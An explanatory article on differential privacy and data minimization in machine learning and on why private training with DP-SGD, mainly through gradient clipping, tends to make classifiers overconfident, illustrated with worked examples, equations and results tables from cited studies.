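# How differential privacy and data minimization affect model calibration and abstention

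## What do differential privacy, calibration and abstention each mean?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the output of a computation. It began as a way to answer questions about databases of sensitive records, such as hospital admissions, and is now the usual way to train a machine-learning model on personal data with a provable privacy guarantee. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes DP as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. Data minimization, a principle of data protection law, means collecting and keeping only the personal data that a purpose needs.

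Calibration and abstention concern how a model behaves in use. A doctor who reads "pneumonia, 90%" on a screen needs such predictions to be right about 90% of the time, and would like the system to hand over the case when its answer is probably wrong. Privacy protection changes the training that produces this percentage, so researchers have asked whether it also makes the percentage less reliable.

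### The guarantee

Suppose a hospital trains a model on a dataset D of patient records. A neighbour of D, written D′, is the same dataset with one record added or removed. The training algorithm A has to be random, so that two runs on the same data may return different models. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, a guide for practitioners, give the definition in its standard form. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

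P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If one person's record is added to the data, the probability of any outcome, such as the finished model flagging a certain patient as high-risk, can rise to at most e^ε times what it was, plus a small allowance δ. The same limit holds when a record is removed, because either dataset can be D.

At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so an outcome with a 1% chance without the patient's record has at most a 2.7% chance with it, plus δ. If ε and δ are both zero, the output cannot depend on the data at all, which makes it perfectly private but useless. The factor grows quickly with ε, to about 20 at ε = 3 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. Ponomareva and colleagues report that analysts typically keep ε below 1 for simple database queries but accept values up to 10 in deep learning. Read literally, the upper end of that range is a loose guarantee, because at ε = 8 one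 record could raise the chance of an outcome from 1 in 3,000 to near certainty.

The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, treats δ as a failure probability, the chance of events that the ε part of the bound may ignore, and suggests a value like one in a million. Whether that is small enough depends on the number of records. In the worst case that Ponomareva and colleagues consider, each record has a probability δ of producing some telltale output that gives its presence away. With a million records and δ at one in a million, an attacker would expect one success, so δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. (The Gaussian noise in private training does not fail in this all-or-nothing way. When the stated ε does not hold, some weaker one does.)

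The protection that a given ε provides also depends on what counts as a record and what counts as a "neighbour", so two papers that both report ε = 8 may not offer the same protection. If a record is a single training example, a patient with twenty scans in the data has twenty records, and the guarantee for the patient is far weaker than the guarantee for a scan. Ponomareva and colleagues show that ε = 2 per example becomes ε = 40 for a person who contributes twenty examples, which is hardly a guarantee. Some researchers also define neighbours by changing one record into any other instead of adding or removing it, and the same ε is then a guarantee roughly twice as strong.

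DP does not hide facts about people in general. If the records show that smokers get lung cancer more often, a private model can learn this and apply it to a smoker who was never in the data.

### One step of private training

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the algorithm takes a small random batch of examples and computes the gradient, which lists how fast the error grows as each of the model's parameters increases. It then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

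The obvious way to make this private would be to train as usual and add noise to the finished parameters. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, decided against it. In general there is no useful, tight bound on how far one example can move the final parameters, and noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model. They limited each example's influence during training instead. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, is still the standard one, and a step of it goes like this:

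1. Draw a random group of examples, picking each one independently with the same small probability, so that about L of them come in.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example. (Ordinary SGD needs only the average.)
3. Clip: if the length of g exceeds a threshold C, shrink g to length C, and otherwise leave it alone. In symbols, g becomes g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by L.
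5. Move the parameters a small distance against this noisy average.

As an example, suppose a model has two parameters, the group has two examples and C = 1. The first example's gradient is (3, 4), with length 5, and the second's is (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5. Clipping shrinks the first to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the second unchanged, so the sum is (0.9, 1.2). If the noise is (−0.5, 0.7), the noisy sum is (0.4, 1.9) and the average is (0.2, 0.95). Ordinary SGD would average the original gradients and get (1.65, 2.2).

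Without clipping, the noise could not guarantee privacy, because gradients have no known maximum length. One unusual record could shift the sum by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to mask it. After clipping, one record can shift the sum by at most C, so noise proportional to C is enough. But clipping also changes the relative influence of examples, which matters for overconfidence. In the toy case, the first example has ten times the influence of the second before clipping and only twice the influence afterwards.

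The noise in step 4 does not grow with the size of the group. It swamps a sum of two gradients and barely disturbs a sum of several thousand, which is one reason why private training works better with large groups and large datasets. The settings are delicate all the same. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, lists *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*

The most sensitive settings are the clipping threshold, the amount of noise, the learning rate, the batch size and even the network's activation function.

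### Two rules of accounting

The first rule, called post-processing, is that anyone can transform a differentially private output in any way without weakening its privacy guarantee, as long as the transformation does not use the original data again. The rule covers every prediction of a privately trained model and any confidence score computed from those predictions.

The second is composition, which means that privacy loss adds up when the same data is used repeatedly. Steinke gives the example of an employer who pays for health benefits and regularly sees how many employees are in treatment for cancer. Each count looks harmless alone, but if the count rises by one on the day a new employee starts, the two counts together reveal that person's illness. Adding noise to each count obscures the difference, but this protection weakens with every further count. In the simplest version of the rule,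 k analyses that each satisfy ε-DP together satisfy kε-DP. Steinke compares ε to a budget that a system's designer divides among its parts. A larger share makes one part's answer more accurate but leaves less for the others.

Training takes thousands of steps, and simply adding up the privacy loss from each one would exhaust any reasonable privacy budget. Allowing a small δ permits a tighter total, which a procedure called a privacy accountant tracks during training. Abadi and colleagues give an example with 10,000 steps, each using 1% of the data, at σ = 4 and a δ of one in 100,000. For the same training and noise, the best earlier theorem gives an ε of about 9.34, and their accountant gives about 1.26. A reported ε is therefore an upper bound on the leakage, and part of it may come from the method used to calculate the total.

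The second rule has an exception. If two algorithms run on separate parts of the data, with no record in both, their budgets do not add, and the total is the larger of the two. A developer can therefore train a model on most of the records and adjust its confidences on the rest without adding the budgets of the two steps.

### Data minimization

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), states the principle of data minimization in Article 5(1)(c), which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Article 5(1)(e) limits how long an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, tells organisations to work out the minimum they need for their purpose,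 and to hold that much and no more.

Parts of the GDPR are being renegotiated. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes changes concerning pseudonymised data, sensitive data and the legal grounds for AI training, and talks with the European Parliament had not yet begun.

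Data minimization can mean several things in machine learning. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the subject, distinguishes removing whole examples from reducing what each example contains. A hospital might do the first by including fewer patients, and the second by dropping the postcode from every record or storing an age range instead of an exact age. These choices can affect a model quite differently, since the first leaves it fewer cases to learn from and the second leaves it less information about each case.

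Minimization limits what goes into the system, and DP limits how much any one input can affect what comes out. Staab and colleagues point out that in the most common form of DP, the hospital still collects every record in full, and the guarantee protects patients only against somebody who sees the model. A thief who copies the hospital's database still gets every record. Minimization reduces what the thief gets, because the hospital cannot leak data it never collected. But minimization provides no numerical guarantee like ε. A model trained on few records may memorise all of them, and deleting postcodes does not bound what an attacker can infer from the remaining fields.

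Differential privacy (DP) and data minimization can conflict. Staab and colleagues note that DP needs more records to reach a given accuracy, while minimization means collecting fewer, although DP also benefits from dropping irrelevant attributes.

### Calibration

A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Its prediction is the answer with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. In the example Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use to explain calibration in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 should be right. Perfect calibration means the same holds at every level of confidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, adopt this version, which considers only the top answer, because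 the stricter version, which covers the probabilities of all the answers, is hard to check when there are many classes.

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into a number. Sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (number in bin / total number) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

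Here are ten predictions, six of them right:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.27. The model is overconfident in the first two bins and underconfident in the third, and the absolute value keeps these errors from cancelling. The third bin has only one prediction, so its accuracy can only be 0 or 1, and we can learn almost nothing about the model from its gap of 0.4. ECE needs many predictions, and its value depends on the choice of bins.

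### Abstention and ranking

Abstention lets a system decline to answer. In the arrangement that Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023), in *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, describe, a second function gives every input a score for how doubtful the model's answer is. If the score stays within a threshold, the answer goes out, and otherwise the system declines and may pass the case to a person. The simplest score is just low confidence. Two numbers then describe the result: the answer rate, which is the share of inputs that get an answer (most papers call it coverage), and the accuracy on those inputs. A stricter threshold lowers the first and should raise the second. (Another way to express doubt is to return a set of possible answers, built to contain the true one with a chosen probability.)

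Abstaining does not always improve accuracy. If the model in the table answers only when its confidence is 0.8 or above, its answer rate falls to 50%, and it gets three of five answers right. Its accuracy is then 60%, the same as when it answered everything.

Abstention requires discrimination, which means that right answers score higher than wrong ones, however high or low the scores are overall. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

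A model can do perfectly on calibration or discrimination and still do badly on the other. For example, two models might each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its right and wrong answers all tie, so its AUROC is 0.5 and any confidence threshold lets through all ten answers or none. Model B gives its seven right answers a confidence of 0.99 and its three wrong ones 0.9. Its average confidence is 0.96 against an accuracy of 0.7, and its ECE is about 0.28. But its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.95 lets through exactly the seven right answers.

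Model B is also easier to repair. A simple function that keeps the high scores unchanged and lowers the rest would fix its confidences without changing their order. No function of the score can separate Model A's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same score.

The accounting rules also apply to abstention. Applying a threshold fixed in advance to a private model's confidence is post-processing, so it uses no additional privacy budget. Some methods instead train several models on the same data and average their predictions, which counts as composition. Rabanser and colleagues estimate that this divides the ε available to each model by roughly the square root of the number of models, so with ten models, each must train with about a third of the total ε.

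### Unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the data the model was trained on. For a model trained on chest X-rays of adults, it could be an X-ray of a child, an image from a new type of scanner, or a photograph of food. OOD detection also uses a score and a threshold, and AUROC can measure how well the score ranks inputs, with unfamiliar inputs as the positive cases and familiar ones as the negative.

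Detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is a different task from spotting likely errors. A blurry X-ray of an adult may be hard to classify even though it resembles the training data. A photograph of lunch does not resemble that data, but a classifier whose only labels are "pneumonia" and "healthy" must still divide all its probability between them, and may well give one of them 0.99. Good calibration on ordinary patients does not prevent this, because the calibration methods that Guo and colleagues review all assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, and an OOD input violates that assumption.

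## Why does private training make classifiers overconfident?

Most of the evidence suggests that DP-SGD causes overconfidence mainly through clipping rather than noise. A model with a single parameter is enough to show how clipping can cause overconfidence without any noise.

### A model with one parameter

Suppose that a group of patients all look the same to a model, and that 80% of them have pneumonia. The model has one parameter, z, and gives everyone in the group the same probability of pneumonia:

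q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

(A score like z, before its conversion into a probability, is a logit.) The calibrated answer is q = 0.8, and ordinary training finds it. The standard loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the true label. Under this loss, the gradient from a patient with pneumonia pushes z up with strength 1 − q, and the gradient from a healthy patient pushes z down with strength q. If p is the share of patients with pneumonia, the two sides balance when

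p(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, so q = p.

At q = 0.8 there are four sick patients for every healthy one, but each healthy patient's gradient is four times as large (0.8 against 0.2).

Now clip the gradients at C = 0.5. The sick patients' pushes of 0.2 stay as they are, while the healthy patients' pushes shrink from 0.8 to 0.5. The sick side now outweighs the healthy side, so q rises. As q rises the sick patients push less, and the sides balance again when

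p(1 − q) = (1 − p)C, so q = 1 − C(1 − p)/p.

For C = 0.5, the formula gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875, and for C = 0.1 it gives 0.975. It applies when p is above one half and C is below p. If C is 0.8 or more in this example, clipping has no effect at the balance point, so the model stays calibrated.

| Clipping threshold | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 80% | 0 | 0.50 |
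| 0.5 | 0.875 | 80% | 0.075 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.975 | 80% | 0.175 | 0.76 |

The model predicts pneumonia for everyone in all three rows, so its confidence changes but its accuracy doesn't. If C shrinks further, the confidence approaches 1 and the ECE approaches the error rate, 0.2. The loss in the last row is higher than the 0.69 the model would get by giving everyone a probability of 0.5.

The noise in DP-SGD does not contribute to the overconfidence. It averages zero, so it would make z fluctuate around the balance point without moving that point.

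The pneumonia example is simpler than a real network, which has millions of parameters and whose gradient length depends on the input as well as on the size of the error, but it is a case of a more general result. *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (2020) proves that training a generalised linear model, such as logistic regression, with clipped gradients amounts to minimising a different loss function. In the example, the new loss rises more slowly than the old one as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

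More data does not fix this, because the model is converging to the wrong target. In a simulation of logistic regression with C = 1, *Differentially private inference via noisy optimization* (2021) found a bias in the estimates that did not shrink as the sample grew. The same comparison for linear regression showed no lasting bias. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) shows that clipping can cause no bias if the gradients are spread evenly in opposite directions. The pneumonia gradients are far from even, with many small ones in one direction and a few large ones in the other.

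### How large the effect is

The main measurements come from Zhang and colleagues, who compared private and ordinary training on seven tasks in 2022. They started from models already trained on public data, because private training works best that way. For the four text tasks, they fine-tuned all of RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards. For the three image tasks, they left a vision model (ViT or ResNet-50) unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on the features it computes. The private models in this table all have ε = 8:

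| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, private | ECE, ordinary | ECE, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 (photographs of dishes) | 82.5% | 75.8% | 0.035 | 0.154 |
| SUN397 (types of scene) | 70.4% | 68.4% | 0.106 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images of objects) | 83.0% | 79.5% | 0.079 | 0.090 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 91.4% | 85.0% | 0.028 | 0.149 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 86.4% | 82.8% | 0.070 | 0.166 |
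| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 90.4% | 86.9% | 0.089 | 0.130 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 93.2% | 89.2% | 0.043 | 0.105 |

Private training raised the ECE on every task, more than quadrupling it on Food101 and QNLI and adding about one percentage point on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by two to seven points.

The four private text models also have an ECE almost equal to their error rate. The QNLI model is wrong 15.0% of the time and has an ECE of 0.149. The MNLI model is wrong 17.2% of the time and has an ECE of 0.166. If a model were certain of every answer, its ECE would equal its error rate, because that would be the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. As C shrinks, the pneumonia model approaches this limit of complete certainty. The confidence histograms fit this reading, since nearly all of the private model's answers on MNLI have a confidence close to 1.

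This also helps explain the modest gap on QQP. The ordinary model has an error rate of 9.6% and an ECE of 0.089, so its confidence was already close to 100% on nearly all inputs. Private training could make it only slightly more overconfident unless it also increased the error rate.

The researchers saw the same crowding at the extremes in a much simpler case, a logistic regression trained to separate 10,000 points drawn from two overlapping clouds. The private and non-private models had similar accuracy, but the private model's probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, even though many points in the overlap could have come from either cloud.

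### Clipping or noise?

To find out which part of DP-SGD was responsible, Zhang and colleagues first raised C while keeping ε fixed. This meant less clipping but more noise, since the noise grows with C. Calibration improved, whereas it should have got worse if noise were the problem. On the two clouds, raising C from 0.1 to 1 greatly improved calibration and barely affected accuracy.

On MNLI, the ECE fell only slightly. A likely reason is that most gradients in a large network are much longer than the clipping threshold C. Doubling C then doubles the length of nearly all the clipped gradients and leaves their relative influence unchanged. Changing C makes little difference unless C is close to the typical gradient length.

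In another experiment, training with noise but no clipping gave a low ECE and high accuracy. The resulting model has no privacy guarantee, but the result shows that this amount of noise does not cause overconfidence by itself.

Their own results for a stricter privacy budget show that noise can also worsen calibration, at least together with clipping. For the image tasks, they also trained models at ε = 3 with the same clipping threshold and number of passes through the data, so the main change was more noise. The ECE rose from 0.130 to 0.281 on SUN397 and from 0.154 to 0.246 on Food101, but hardly changed on CIFAR-10. The batches for these tasks held only 32 examples, compared with 1,000 to 6,000 for text, which made the noise large relative to the gradients. Perhaps the random steps accumulate in the classifier's many weights and make its scores more extreme, though the experiment was not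 designed to test this.

### Lower accuracy, regularisation and overfitting

Private models are less accurate than ordinary ones, and less accurate models tend to be less well calibrated. The overconfidence could be a side effect of lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested this by stopping ordinary training early, when accuracy was within one percentage point of the private model's, and found that the gap in ECE remained.

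A second test supported the same conclusion. Several private models trained on MNLI with different values of ε fell roughly on a straight line, with lower ECE at higher accuracy. Models that are always nearly certain would show this pattern, because their ECE is close to their error rate. The ordinary model had a much lower ECE than an extension of the line would predict for its accuracy.

Another possible explanation is regularisation, which means limiting how closely a model fits its training data. Clipping and noise do this, and so do common techniques that don't protect privacy: weight decay, which penalises large parameters; dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training; and early stopping. If regularisation caused the overconfidence, these techniques should cause it too.

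In the published table of these results, the rows for weight decay of 0.1, dropout of 0.1, and stopping after eight epochs (passes through the data) are identical. These were the default settings, and an appendix explains that the researchers reused some results, so all three rows come from one training run. That run has an accuracy of 86.8% on MNLI and an ECE of 0.187, which is higher than the private model's. If the rows were mistaken for separate runs, they would look like three pieces of evidence against the clipping account.

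But the ECE of 0.187 looks wrong. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so a model that is only ever overconfident cannot have an ECE above its error rate, which here is 13.2%. An ECE of 0.187 would require a good deal of underconfidence, which nothing else in the table suggests. The model stopped after six epochs has an ECE of 0.036, and on Scitail, a related dataset, the suspicious run scores about the same as the neighbouring runs. It is safer to leave the figure out.

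Without it, the regularised models have ECEs between 0.029 and 0.063 on MNLI, far below the private model's 0.166. The closest match to the private model is the one with dropout of 0.3, which has an accuracy of 83.8%, one point higher than the private model's, and an ECE of 0.063. Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularisation usually improves calibration but lowers accuracy, whereas private training makes both worse. The early-stopping results fit this description well. The dropout results fit it less well, since increasing dropout from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered accuracy and raised the ECE.

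Overfitting is the usual explanation when an ordinary network is overconfident. The network can memorise its training labels, becoming almost certain about the training examples and right about almost all of them, so it is well calibrated on those examples. On new data it is just as certain but makes more mistakes. The sign of overfitting is therefore a low ECE on the training data and a high one on the test data.

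On QNLI, the privately trained model had a high ECE on both training and test data, and the gap between the two was smaller than for the ordinary model. Memorisation cannot be the explanation, because the private model was confidently wrong about examples it had trained on, and DP makes memorisation harder. The cause must be either the solution that training converges to or how training reaches it. Similarly, the pneumonia model's confidence of 0.975 is wrong even for the patients it was trained on.

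Finally, the private model was close to 100% confident even when its training labels justified only 60% confidence. Zhang and colleagues ran this test because the datasets' designers meant each example to have one clear answer, so near-certainty might have been appropriate. They replaced a random 60% or 80% of the MNLI training labels with a class drawn at random from the three. With 60% replaced, a label is still right 60% of the time (40% untouched, plus a third of the rest), so the best possible model would be 60% confident.

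### Training in infinitely small steps

In *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2021) had already given a theoretical argument against clipping. They analyzed private training as the steps become infinitely small, which turns a random process into a smooth curve that calculus can describe.

In this limit, the noise disappears. Suppose each step becomes 100 times smaller and training takes 100 times as many steps. The gradients point in roughly the same direction from one step to the next, so their total effect stays the same. The noise is independent at each step, so it partly cancels. The sum of independent moves grows with the square root of their number, so the total noise is 10 times smaller. As the steps shrink further, it approaches zero.

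The effect of clipping does not shrink, because clipping distorts every step in a consistent way. To describe the distortion, Bu and colleagues use a matrix H called the neural tangent kernel. It has one entry for each pair of training examples, which measures how much a step taken for one example changes the model's output on the other. If v lists how the loss changes with each output, then ordinary training changes the loss at the rate

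−v H vᵀ.

The matrix H has the property that v H vᵀ is never negative, so the loss never goes up. Clipping multiplies each example's contribution by its own factor, which is 1 or less. With these factors on the diagonal of a matrix D, the rate becomes

−v H D vᵀ.

This can be positive, because H D may lack the property that H has. The loss may then rise during training, even with no noise and perfect, tiny steps. In the pneumonia model with C = 0.1, the loss falls until q reaches 0.8, then rises as clipped training moves q to 0.975. If C is too large to clip anything, D drops out and the loss falls steadily.

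The researchers saw something similar in a real model when they trained BERT, another early language model, on SNLI, a dataset with three possible answers. Under tight clipping, its loss did not fall, although its accuracy kept improving. Late in training, the model got 74.1% of its answers right, but its test loss was 1.79, worse than the 1.10 it would have scored by giving each answer a probability of one third.

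In the final abstract, from 2023, Bu and colleagues conclude that noise affects only privacy, and clipping affects only convergence and calibration. This holds in the limit, which leaves out several important factors.

The most important caveat is the privacy budget. The noise vanishes only if σ stays fixed while the number of steps grows, and every extra step increases the privacy loss. To keep ε the same over 100 times as many steps, full-batch training needs about ten times as much noise in each step, which cancels the reduction. The limit therefore describes training whose privacy loss grows without bound. In practice, the noise is small if the batches are large enough, and Bu and colleagues rely on this. They point out that the best private models use learning rates around 0.0001 and batches of thousands of examples, or even a million. They also say that noise will have an effect when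 it and the learning rate are not small, as with a strict privacy budget.

Another gap is that the theory explains how clipping can stop the loss from falling but does not derive the overconfidence. The theorems assume that the model is flexible enough to fit every training example separately. If the loss then settles under the usual form of clipping, it settles at zero. The model is certain and right about all its training data, which is perfect calibration on that data and the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues measured. The pneumonia model ends up overconfident because it breaks the flexibility assumption. Its identical patients have different labels, so no model can fit them all. In the first version of the paper, Bu and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis covers the final phase of training, and that private training usually stops earlier because the privacy budget runs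 out.

The paper relies on experiments for that. In the first version, a small network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1.96 had an average confidence of 75.3% and an accuracy of 47.6%. Its ECE was 20.0%, against 13.9% without privacy. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the revised paper reports an ECE of 0.4% without privacy, 2.3% with C = 1 and 0.7% with C = 200. The two private models had the same ε, and the researchers adjusted the learning rate so that the total noise was also the same.

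That is good evidence that clipping causes overconfidence, but the two models also differed in learning rate. Keeping the noise equal required a learning rate 200 times smaller for the model with the larger C. Gradients small enough to avoid clipping in both models therefore moved that model much less, which may be enough on its own to make it less confident. The tightly clipped classifiers were also underconfident in some confidence bins, where they were highly accurate.

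The revised paper also contains an exception. A pre-trained vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 0.9% with private training and tight clipping, and 1.3% without privacy. Its accuracy was about 97%, so overconfidence could have added at most about three points to its ECE.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer work supports the role of clipping but not the claim that noise is irrelevant. *Laplace Sample Information* (2025) measures how much each CIFAR-10 training example informs the finished model. Tighter clipping reduced this information and made it more even across examples, while adding noise had no visible effect on its distribution. The clipping explanation depends on this levelling of influence, but these results do not measure calibration.

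*Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) compared training RoBERTa on the film-review task with clipping alone and with both clipping and noise. The noisy runs had higher validation loss at every checkpoint under all four clipping settings. The gap was largest in the first 100 steps and narrowed later. Noise therefore slowed training, but we can't tell from these runs how much of the final performance gap comes from noise and how much from clipping.

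In *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026) varied the training noise on MNIST to reach different privacy budgets, keeping the number of steps fixed. The ECE of standard DP-SGD was 2.3% at ε = 8, 2.7% at ε = 2 and 3.4% at ε = 0.5. Calibration was worse with more noise, but accuracy also fell from 97.5% to 94.0%, which may explain some of the change. Methods that adjust the clipping during training mostly did better, by at most 0.4 points. The comparison doesn't include a model trained without privacy, so it cannot show how much of the calibration error is due to private training.

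Noise may even make text-generating models less confident, since *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) finds that private training can spread probability onto continuations that don't appear in the training data.

Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh trained models with clipping but no privacy noise in *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (November 2026), the most direct new test of clipping. They used a method that saves memory by never computing a gradient. It moves all the parameters slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and estimates the slope from the change in the loss. They clipped this estimate separately for each example.

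With RoBERTa on SNLI, the ECE was 0.021 without clipping, 0.107 with moderate clipping and 0.137 with tighter clipping. Most of the clipped models' predictions had confidence above 0.9. These models were more accurate than the unclipped one, at about 83% compared with 81%, even though their loss was higher.

Gollapudi and colleagues trace both effects to the same cause. When clipping is tight, every example has about the same influence, however badly the model fits it, so training becomes something like a majority vote. In the pneumonia example, a vote would push q to 1. Examples with long gradients lose influence. Some of these have wrong labels, and reducing their influence makes the model more accurate. With 30% of the training labels deliberately corrupted, the clipped model reached 73.7% accuracy and the unclipped one 68.1%. Others have correct labels but are hard or ambiguous, and these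 examples normally penalise overconfidence.

They tested the second part of this explanation by removing the hard examples and training without clipping. They took the mislabelled examples out of a small training set, along with the correctly labelled examples that clipping had affected most often, which were about 15% of the total. This was enough to make the model overconfident. It placed over 53% of its predictions in the top confidence bin, compared with about 23% for a model trained with the hard examples included, and its ECE was 0.057 rather than 0.032.

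The loss of hard examples does not explain the whole effect, because clipped training on the same reduced set gave an ECE of 0.149. The researchers attribute the rest to clipping among the remaining examples, some of which are still harder than others. Their method is gradient-free, whereas DP-SGD clips true gradients. When they clipped true gradients, accuracy hardly changed (88.2% against 87.8%), so the gain in accuracy seems particular to their method. Their calibration results also come from the gradient-free method, and they carry over to DP-SGD only if losing hard examples has the same effect there.

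## Does private training always worsen calibration?

Private training does not always worsen calibration, but the best counterexample is weaker than it looks. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained classifiers on five datasets with 591,884 chest X-rays in total. Private training roughly halved the ECE, but it also made the classifiers worse at distinguishing patients with a disease from those without it.

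The researchers mainly wanted to know which starting point loses the least accuracy under DP, and ECE was one of eight measures. Their network, with about 50 million parameters, started from random weights, from training on labeled photographs or unlabeled web images, or from training on another set of chest X-rays, with or without DP. They fine-tuned it from each starting point on each dataset, without privacy and at four budgets, with ε at most 1, 3, 6 or 9. Each classifier gives a separate probability for each of five labels: a partly collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia, and "no finding". The privacy guarantee covers one X-ray, so it is weaker for a patient with several.

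These are the averages over the five datasets, without privacy and at ε ≤ 1:

| Starting point | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, private | ECE, ordinary | ECE, private | Brier score, ordinary | Brier score, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.639 | 0.521 | 0.305 | 0.058 | 0.227 | 0.127 |
| Labelled photographs | 0.846 | 0.668 | 0.167 | 0.075 | 0.146 | 0.117 |
| Unlabelled web images | 0.857 | 0.732 | 0.163 | 0.087 | 0.143 | 0.115 |
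| Chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.172 | 0.084 | 0.146 | 0.102 |
| Chest X-rays, with DP | 0.844 | 0.772 | 0.160 | 0.089 | 0.142 | 0.112 |

ECE fell with private training for all five starting points. For the best one, ordinary training on chest X-rays, ECE fell from 0.172 to 0.084 and AUROC fell from 0.871 to 0.821. But the private network that started from random weights had the lowest ECE in the table, 0.058, and its AUROC of 0.521 is barely better than chance. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues point this out and recommend reporting a ranking measure alongside any calibration measure.

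### How a useless model gets a perfect ECE

Suppose that 15% of patients have pneumonia, and a model predicts a 0.15 probability of pneumonia for every patient. Its ECE is zero, but its predictions reflect only how common pneumonia is.

The Brier score, the last measure in the table, is harder to satisfy this way. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a sick patient as 1 and a healthy one as 0. Lower is better. For this model it is

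0.15 × (1 − 0.15)² + 0.85 × (0 − 0.15)² = 0.1275.

The score splits into three parts. Group the patients by the probability they received. Let group k contain a share s of all patients, with predicted probability p and actual disease frequency f, and let b be the frequency among all patients (the base rate). Then

Brier score = Σ s(p − f)² − Σ s(f − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term is the calibration error. The second, called resolution, measures how far the groups' disease rates spread out from the average. It has a minus sign because spread is good: it means the model has found patients at higher and lower risk. The third term depends only on how common the disease is, so no model can change it. (The split is exact if everyone in a group got the same probability, and approximate for bins that mix several.)

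For example, suppose 15 of 100 patients have pneumonia. A better model separates the patients into a group of 20, of whom 11 are sick, and a group of 80, of whom 4 are sick. The true risks in the two groups are 0.55 and 0.05.

| Probabilities given | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate term | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 | 0.50 |
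| 0.55 and 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.1275 | 0.0875 | 0.81 |
| 0.87 and 0.23 | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.040 | 0.1275 | 0.134 | 0.81 |

ECE does not distinguish between the first two models. The third ranks patients exactly as well as the second, but its probabilities are so inflated that its Brier score is worse than the useless model's.

The ordinary X-ray models seem to be in the same position as the third model. The study lists how common each finding is in each test set. Those figures imply that a model that gave every patient the base rate for each finding would have an average Brier score of about 0.118. All five ordinary models do worse than that because their probabilities are poor, even though four of them rank patients well, with AUROCs around 0.85. Among the private models, the one that started from chest X-rays clearly beats the base-rate forecast, with a score of 0.102. The one that started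 from labelled photographs only matches it, and the one that started from random weights does worse.

### The probable cause

The study does not explain why the ECE fell, but its methods suggest that it fell because the ordinary models were trained to overstate the probability of rare diseases.

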